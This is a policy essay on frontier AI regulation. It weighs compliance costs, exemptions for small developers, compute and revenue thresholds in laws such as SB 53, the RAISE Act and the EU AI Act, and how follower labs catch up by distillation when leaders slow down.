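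This pattern seems to arise because legislators exempt small firms from many rules. A growing firm loses these exemptions before it is large enough to hand compliance work to specialists and spread their salaries over a big workforce. Trebbi and colleagues also tested whether government agencies enforce the rules more strictly against firms of some sizes, and found no evidence that this explains the pattern.

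For AI, this suggests that paperwork may burden mid-sized developers most, just after they cross a threshold. The comparison is loose because a laboratory with a few hundred employees can spend billions on computing power. The study also leaves out the one-time cost of setting up a compliance system and the profits that firms forgo because of a rule, so it cannot show how many companies a rule discourages from starting or what a delay costs.

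In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a drug works, clinical trials, and minimum standards for research and manufacturing, according to *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies* (2024). Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared how drug regulation affected American companies with large and small research budgets, using British productivity trends to estimate what would have happened without the American rules. The small companies' research productivity fell drastically. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently gained overall, because weaker competition brought them more in sales than they lost. A large company could therefore have a reason to welcome a costly rule. These estimates depend on the assumption that American companies would otherwise have followed the British trend.

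Drug companies have to pay for trials of each product and wait for the results before they can sell it. A small company with one promising drug may have no other income during that time, whereas the small developer in the calculation above keeps selling its old model. How far Thomas's result applies to AI therefore depends on what the law requires. A duty to publish reports has little in common with drug approval, but the government power to block training or releases that Amodei suggests would be much more like it, especially for a start-up that has not yet sold anything.

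The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is an example of a digital rule that covers companies of every size. *Privacy & market concentration*, a research presentation by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), gives two reasons why such a law might favour large suppliers. They have more resources for compliance, and business customers may prefer them because their products are better.

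Their later article, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites and their suppliers of services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining most. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that most suppliers lost market share while Google gained. Small suppliers therefore lost business partly because of their customers' choices, regardless of what they spent on compliance themselves.

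The GDPR may also have kept new products off the market. In the model in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a developer launches an app if the expected revenue exceeds the cost of building it. A developer would build an app that costs €10,000 and is expected to earn €13,000, but not if a law raises the cost to €12,000 and lowers the expected revenue to €11,500. The owner of an existing app has already paid to build it, so they weigh only the cost of compliance against future revenue.

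Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, since developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. If the same is true of AI start-ups, a fixed cost would eliminate some that would have become leaders as well as those that would have failed.

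A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the GDPR caused the apps to disappear. Google was clearing outdated apps from its store at the time, and more than 116,000 of them disappeared in a single day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, whose apps had to follow the same law, saw no comparable drop.

This seriously weakens the estimate that the law removed a third of all apps. But Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey could not reach developers who had already gone out of business. Google's clear-out does not explain the developers' answers, so the law probably did remove some apps, though far fewer than a third.

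### Cost estimates for AI laws

Few people have estimated the cost of complying with frontier AI laws, and their estimates are rough. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) puts the cost of the EU's duties for general-purpose models at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. For a $1 billion model, that would be $700,000 to $13.4 million. The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter requirements, based the estimate on a draft by the European Parliament. The estimate also doesn't measure sales lost to a delay.

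*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher, older estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total expense, or cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither figure is specific to the duties of companies that train frontier models.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. It sets baseline duties for all providers and adds safety and security duties only for providers of models with "systemic risk", as Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance*. There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of complying with the final code.

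Leading companies have already done some of the compliance work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares the draft code's safety measures with documents from over a dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and finds relevant passages in their existing safety frameworks and model descriptions. A newcomer has to develop its own procedures, although it can study the published ones. Companies that operate in several countries have a further advantage, because a developer can prepare its European documents in a form that other regulators will also accept, which spreads the cost over more sales (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*).

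The available estimate of compliance costs for New York's RAISE Act comes from a critic of the bill. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the work it would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $100.61 an hour, a lawyer's wage taken from a California cost study, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $283,000. That is 0.06% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.57% for one with sales of $50 million.

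This estimate is for the bill before legislators amended it, when it still required regular outside audits. It counts only working hours, so it leaves out auditors' fees, computing power for tests, secure facilities and lost time. Rinehart takes the wide range of the language models' answers as a sign that the law's cost is unpredictable, but the range may only show that language models are poor at estimating that cost.

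Official estimates are not much firmer. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a rule, proposed by the US Commerce Department under President Biden, that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to involve at most 15 companies. The average would be 333 hours per company if 15 companies had to report, but 1,000 hours if only five did. Industry groups called the total much too low, while the estimates that Rinehart obtained from language models ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company for the first year.

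California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, has no known public cost estimate either. It is probably cheaper to follow than the original New York bill because, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, it does not require annual outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that details such as reporting deadlines still matter for small companies. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company of any size may need someone on call at weekends to meet the shorter deadline. New York's maximum fine for repeated violations, $3 million, would be 6% of annual revenue for the small developer in the example and 0.006% for the leader.

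Even if the highest estimate for New York were ten times too low, compliance would cost $2.8 million in the first year, while a month's delay costs the leader in the example $1 billion. Sacks is therefore right that large laboratories can afford these duties. But by the same comparison, most of a slowdown's cost to the leaders would come from lost time, which his argument about fixed costs does not address.

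Automation may also make the paperwork cheaper, though it would not shorten a mandatory 60-day wait. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Small companies would benefit most relative to their revenue, provided that regulators accept the results and the companies can buy good enough systems.

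### Exempting small developers

Legislators can answer much of Sacks's objection by exempting small developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that because training a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars, a threshold in training compute lets regulators target potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers. It concedes that such thresholds are not infallible.

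New York's amended law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A business that builds an internal assistant on Claude or ChatGPT, for example, has no duties under it. The complaint about small custom models therefore mostly does not apply to laws of this kind.

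Sacks made a similar distinction in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and told them to stop pretending that they need evaluators to police competitors who are behind it. A rule that covered only the frontier would address that complaint, but Sacks would presumably still oppose it because he thinks the two companies can slow down without a law.

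The exemption does little for a developer just above the threshold. A start-up that raises enough money to train one very large model may owe the fixed costs before it has any sales. An additional revenue threshold can spare it some duties, but it takes on those duties as it grows, much like the mid-sized firms that Trebbi and colleagues studied. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing power becomes cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

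The boundary is also unclear for companies that retrain someone else's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes auditing developers that significantly extend a frontier model's capabilities through further training. This might include some makers of custom models, depending on what counts as significant.

Customers may require audits even from developers that the law exempts. Once the largest developers have audit reports, a bank or a hospital may ask every supplier for one, and an exempt developer would have to pay for a voluntary audit or lose the contract. The GDPR studies make this plausible because they found that websites favoured large suppliers when the law made handling personal data riskier. They are only partial evidence, since the GDPR applied to small suppliers too.

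An exemption is justified only if small models are safe. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially open-weight models, which users can customise until few safeguards remain. If some of these models are dangerous enough to need an audit, their developers are the least able to pay for it. To include them, a government could charge fees in proportion to revenue or pay for the audits itself.

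## Rules that cover only the largest developers

Most American frontier AI laws passed so far exempt small developers and bind only the largest. The argument for these laws assumes that the gravest risks arise first at the frontier, that few companies operate there, that small developers should be spared the cost of compliance, and that legislators can draw a line that tracks risk. The first three assumptions are largely right. The fourth is the main problem, because a law must set its threshold by something officials can measure, such as computing power or revenue, and neither measures danger.

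### Why target the frontier

A dangerous capability usually appears first in one of the most capable models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

But the danger remains after other developers catch up, because a follower whose model reaches the same capability a year later may have weaker safeguards. The California Legislature acknowledges in the opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. Supporters of targeting can reply that while only a few companies have a capability, officials can study it and software makers can repair what it threatens. This argument is weaker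 if followers catch up quickly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five laboratories and suggests that a government could assess so few by itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

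The obvious gap in these rules is foreign developers, though a state law can formally cover them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. Alibaba's revenue is far above the act's $500 million threshold, so the act would cover a large enough Alibaba model offered in New York. The state could sue the company, but it would have great difficulty checking what happens in a laboratory in China.

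Exempting small developers from a duty is easy to justify when most of its cost is fixed. Khan's objection is about what happens when a start-up outgrows the exemption. She was writing about a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which promised to protect start-ups but did not define its threshold. In her view, the framework's audits and evaluations act as a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier, and whether they entrench incumbents depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

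Legislators can reduce this burden by phasing duties in. A pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a developer 90 days after it first qualifies as large before it must hire an auditor. But Illinois and New York both make large developers share the cost of the office that supervises them, so a developer that newly qualifies must contribute too.

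### The lines in use

California's SB 53 set the two thresholds that New York and Illinois also use. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's law exempts universities' academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois governor signed that state's act in July 2026, and that it is the only one of the three laws to require an annual independent audit of large developers.

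The EU's AI Act has a compute threshold one-tenth of the American one and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the higher American threshold to President Biden's executive order on AI.

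Two proposals combine compute with spending. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill from July, would impose basic duties on every developer above 10^26 FLOP and add more in two steps as the company grows. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests combining the EU's compute threshold with a test of company size.

| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Status |
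|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Main duties: revenue over $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Bill |
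| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million a year, or AI research and development over $1 billion a year | Proposal |

None of the federal bills had become law as of November 2026, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The laws in the table don't limit how fast developers can build AI. They require developers to publish and report information, assess risks and, in some cases, hire auditors. A government that wanted a targeted slowdown would probably reuse one of the existing cutoffs for which developers are covered, and mistakes in the cutoff would then matter more. A company covered by mistake would be delayed by months instead of just having to write some unnecessary reports.

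The thresholds differ most in how they treat companies that are large in only one respect. An example would be a laboratory that has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's framework would cover it because of its spending. California would require it to report serious safety incidents and publish a short description of any model it releases, but would not require a safety framework, because it has no revenue. New York imposes the same duties, but its fines for missing documents and reports apply only to large developers. The Illinois bill was written the same way.

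*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the federal bill, calls this kind of gap the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. An earlier federal draft set its threshold by revenue alone, so a rich laboratory without sales had no duties. The FRONTIER Act only partly closes the gap. The post describes the problem as fixed because the Act's basic duties have no revenue floor, but both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory without sales would therefore still escape the annual audit, however much it spent.

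A company with $50 billion in AI revenue and a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP meets the EU's threshold and Anthropic's, but none of the American laws cover it.

The state laws include affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot avoid the rules by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales. They also count Google's advertising income towards the size of Google DeepMind, whereas Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, a fifth of the figure the company now supports.

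### How a compute line ages

Any compute threshold is a guess about which models will be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models above 10^26 FLOP to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The number became prominent through SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and most supporters saw it as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. Laws often use proxies, so the roughness is not in itself an objection. Caputo (2025) explains that this proxy was attractive because larger pretraining runs produced more capable models in a roughly predictable way, so a regulator could tell what kind of model was coming by watching a company's computing resources.

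As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more models. It also starts to miss some that legislators meant to cover, because developers learn to get the same capability from less computation.

Suppose that a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and that the computation needed for it falls threefold a year. A developer would need 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the same skill after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. After about 2.1 years the requirement would reach 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's. Soon after that, a developer could train a model with the skill without reaching either threshold.

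A threefold yearly improvement is close to the best-known estimate, though the uncertainty is wide. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei guessed that the yearly improvement had risen to about fourfold.

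| Estimate | Fall per year | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |

Algorithmic progress may also not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few innovations that help large models much more than small ones. If that is right, small developers gain less from better algorithms than the table suggests, and those below the threshold will take longer to reach the capabilities it was meant to cover. All these estimates were made before AI systems began to write most of the code at some leading companies, which may have sped up progress.

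A strong model can fall well below the compute thresholds in these rules. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, roughly matched GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

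Distillation lowers the requirement further, because a model that learns from a stronger model's outputs needs less training. The version of RAISE that the New York State Senate passed before the amendment counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing power for it cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such clause, and neither it nor California's act mentions the computation used to train the stronger model.

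Several accounting choices can move a model across the threshold, including whether to count the teacher model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models and discarded attempts, since developers could otherwise leave out large parts of their work. But it would exclude open resources, so a start-up that distils a freely downloadable model might not have to count its teacher, even under these fairly strict principles.

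A training threshold also does not count the computation a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before replying, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both fields.

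Leading companies still plan their next models around ever-larger pretraining runs, so Caputo went too far in taking such developments as a sign that these runs were coming to an end. Training compute is still a guide to a model's capability, but a less reliable one than when legislators chose their thresholds.

### Moving the line, or measuring capability

Officials could update an outdated threshold if the law lets them. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and that the act names better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. In California, a state department must review the definitions in the state's law every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

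The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review the thresholds at least every two years, accounting for algorithmic efficiency, but would allow it only to raise them. Raising them would exempt harmless models that cross the thresholds as computing power gets cheaper, but it wouldn't cover dangerous models that fall below them. To keep covering the models in the example, the threshold would have to fall by two thirds every year.

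The Center for Data Innovation would rather have a federal body define frontier models by what they can do. Anthropic also acknowledges in its framework that a capability threshold may make sense once dangerous models take less computation to train.

A capability threshold would track risk more directly, but it is harder to apply in time. Before a training run starts, a company knows roughly how much computation it will use. The company learns what the model can do only during or after training, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent the training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to test for them.

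The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparing each model with the most advanced ones rather than using a fixed test. This definition always covers the leading model, but it can miss dangerous older ones, because a model that was among the best two years ago no longer qualifies even though it is no safer than it was.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build AI models and mostly stop trying to identify which models are dangerous. The law would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research, or on computing power, passed a certain amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies rather than product by product, because their risky products change too quickly for legislators to list.

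Regulating companies instead of models solves the problem of o1-mini, because OpenAI would have been regulated whatever the size of its latest model. Nobody would have had to decide whether a failed training run counts. Regulators could also address risks not tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or the theft of an unpublished training method. The company is arguably the natural unit to regulate in a slowdown, since limits on research compute and bans on using a new model for research apply to a company's work as a whole.

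Spending thresholds also have accounting problems. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI spending, so a developer that spends more on them reaches the threshold slightly sooner. A threshold applied to whole companies also covers large firms that spend heavily without reaching the frontier, although they can easily afford the paperwork.

The more serious weakness is that these rules miss a follower that builds a capable model at low cost. Such a company can stay below a spending threshold just as it can stay below a compute threshold, and a law that requires a company to exceed both misses more companies than a law that uses either one alone. California's main duties apply only to a company that exceeds both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. If exceeding one were enough, the law would cover o1-mini's developer and the laboratory without sales, but also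 any bank or supermarket with enough revenue that trained a small model. Anthropic's framework is a compromise. It requires every covered company to exceed a low compute threshold and either a revenue or a spending threshold. This works well for the few companies at the frontier today, but it still leaves out a follower with a small budget and a good distilled model.

### Staying just below the line

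When duties begin at a certain size, some companies stay just below it, which economists call bunching. In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, including a requirement to set up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more of them just below 50 employees than just above. From this gap they estimated that the laws cost a larger firm about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They found that workers lost the most, large firms also lost, and small firms gained.

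Part of the gap may come from misreporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared firms' reported headcounts with other payroll records and concluded that many firms reporting 49 employees had more. A developer that chooses how to count its training runs would have a similar opportunity to under-report.

A company's incentive to stay below a compute threshold depends on what the rule requires above it. Few companies would weaken an important model to avoid a report that costs a few hundred thousand dollars, but avoiding a slowdown is a stronger reason to do so. Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP have to wait 90 days before they can help with research. The company can avoid the wait by shrinking the run by a sixth. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that progress makes up for the lost computation in about two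 months.

If the wait really delayed progress by 90 days, any run of up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would be worth shrinking. If it delayed progress by only 30 days, as in the earlier example where researchers keep working with an older model, only runs of up to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would be. Leaders whose models use several times more computation would have little reason to shrink their runs. Mostly followers close to the line would be tempted, and a follower could stay there for years while better algorithms got better results from the same computation.

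No study seems to show AI models clustering just below the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. This is only weak evidence that developers aren't limiting computation to avoid the rules, because the laws are new and developers rarely disclose how much computation they used. Chip makers have certainly designed products to stay below a regulatory threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400. Without that change, Nvidia would have lost a market, which is closer to what a developer would lose in a slowdown than to the burden of a disclosure law.

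### A limit for almost everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would close most of these gaps by setting the threshold low enough to cover nearly every serious developer. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. These rules would apply regardless of a developer's revenue.

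Under MIRI's limits, GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would need supervision. DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal, since its training used about three times the maximum allowed compute. The state laws set their threshold to single out the developers most likely to create a new danger. MIRI wants to stop anyone from creating that danger, so its limits have to cover universities and start-ups too.

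The draft would also require clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in monitored facilities. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore start a run that needs supervision, but a prohibited run would take too long to be useful.

Even this limit would become less effective over time. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in 4.2 years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. The low limit depends on this ban on some kinds of knowledge, which is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips and would intrude on science far more than anything in the American laws.

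MIRI's rule leaves followers much less room to overtake a restrained leader than a targeted rule does. But it requires much more from governments, and few people would accept its burdens unless they shared MIRI's view that advanced AI could end humanity. Someone who mainly wants a few months for safety research has little reason to support placing university laboratories under international supervision.

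### Open-weight models

Targeting only the largest developers is hardest to defend for open-weight models, because a developer's size is a poor guide to the harm its model can do. The developer also cannot watch for abuse or restore safeguards that a user has removed.

Company-size thresholds can also miss open-weight developers, which may have very little revenue because they give their models away. If a start-up with sales of $40 million publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, none of the American laws applies to it. They probably don't apply to a person who removes the model's safeguards either, because California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and removing safeguards takes very little.

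A model behind the frontier may still add danger even if anyone can buy access to a better one. An attacker may find a weaker model that follows every instruction more useful than a stronger one that refuses and whose developer keeps records. Supporters of exempting such models can argue that they add little danger because better ones are already available. This argument is stronger for models far behind the frontier, which are also the ones that independent researchers most need to be able to examine in detail.

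The FRONTIER Act lists the release of a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This timing is sensible because the developer can't reverse the release afterward. But the requirement applies only above 10^26 FLOP, so the start-up in the example would not have to do an assessment before publishing its weights.

A lower threshold for models with published weights than for models kept on a company's own servers would make sense, because a developer cannot undo a mistake once the weights are public. But the cost would fall on developers who earn little from their models, and targeted rules were largely meant to spare these developers. An American threshold also would not stop a foreign laboratory from publishing weights that Americans can download.

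## How other developers respond when the leaders slow down

Under a targeted rule, followers can keep working at full speed while the leaders slow down. How soon they catch up depends on how much of their progress comes from their own work rather than from the leaders.

### Closing a seven-month gap

Suppose two AI developers progress at the same speed, and one is seven months ahead. If a rule slows the leader to three quarters of its normal pace, the follower gains a quarter of a month of progress each month and catches up after 28 months. If the leader stops altogether, the follower catches up in seven months.

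Sacks makes a similar argument about China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore matters.

This arithmetic assumes the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. However, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The skier may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does.

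A single equation can cover both cases. Each month, the lead G changes by

s − r − kG

where s is the leader's pace, r is the pace the follower could manage alone, and kG is what the follower gains by learning from the leader. The wider the gap, the more there is to learn.

If s = 1, r = 0.5 and k = 1/14, a follower seven months behind makes half a month of progress each month by its own work and another half by learning from the leader, so the lead stays at seven months. If the leader slows to s = 0.75, the follower at first gains a quarter of a month per month, as in the simple case. But as the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and slows down too. After a year the lead is still five months, and it eventually settles at 3.5 months. If the leader instead stops, the lead disappears after about 9.7 months.

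Fast-following also makes the effect of a temporary slowdown fade. Without it, a leader that runs at three-quarters pace for a year permanently loses three months of its lead. With it, the leader loses two months and regains more than half of that within a year of returning to full speed.

The values are illustrative. Other combinations of r and k also keep the lead at seven months while the leader runs at full speed, but they produce different results once the leader slows down.

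| Follower's own pace (r) | Long-run lead if the leader slows to 75% | Months to catch up if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (learns nothing from the leader) | None, follower draws level after 28 months | 7.0 |
| 0.75 | Shrinks towards zero | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 months | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 4.7 months | 12.9 |

The leader keeps some lead as long as its pace stays above r. More chips, better researchers, or AI systems that automate the follower's research would raise r. Better secrecy at the leading companies would lower k.

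The equation also assumes that a follower can use everything it sees. IFP points out that the larger an American model is, the less a small Chinese model gains from distilling it. A follower with few chips may therefore gain little from a wider gap.

### How far behind the followers are

Most published estimates of a follower's lag measure how long ago the leaders had the capability that the follower has now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower would need to reach the leaders' current level. The second measure is the one that matters if the leaders stop, and it is a forecast because it depends on future chips and talent.

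According to ChinaTalk, the research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap to account for the time American companies keep new models in-house, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. He suspects that Chinese developers train their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. Public tests therefore probably understate the lag.

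In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). In August, IFP estimated a lag of about eight months for both Chinese and open-weight models. By late November, the trend seemed to have reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months, and that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. A small part of that difference is due to recent changes in Artificial Analysis's tests.

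A lag of seven months is a reasonable middle value, but the range is wide enough to affect policy. If r is 0.5 and the other assumptions stay the same, a follower four months behind would catch up with a stationary leader in five and a half months, while one ten months behind would need almost fourteen.

### What followers owe to the leaders

ChinaTalk considers IFP's estimate of fast-following the best one. The estimate starts from the gap in computing power. According to ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates, based partly on experiments by DeepSeek, that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5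 of those months.

The 13-month estimate depends heavily on the compute ratio. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months. IFP's own August report puts the American advantage at about tenfold, which would account for about 11 months. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. That ratio of about five would account for only eight months, which is about the observed lag, so distillation would explain almost nothing. But national shares are a poor measure of the compute that leading laboratories can use, so a higher ratio is more plausible.

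According to the August report, the American industry estimates that countering distillation could add about seven months to an eight-month lead. Companies that want the government's help against distillation have a reason to give high estimates of its effect. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly concludes that the gap could almost double without distillation.

There is little direct evidence of how many months distillation (training one model on another's outputs) saves a company that is trying to match the frontier. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Distillation can therefore work very well, but the experiment does not measure the time saved, because the teacher was DeepSeek's own model and the student was far weaker.

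Chinese companies evidently find distillation worthwhile. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Distillation has also become more valuable because American developers now use over half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. It gives a follower some of the resulting skills without the expensive trial and error.

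Sceptics doubt how much distillation helps other developers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* favours government action but acknowledges that a teacher model's outputs do not always improve the student model and may not help with reinforcement learning. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times article on the review, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, says distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities but can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems.

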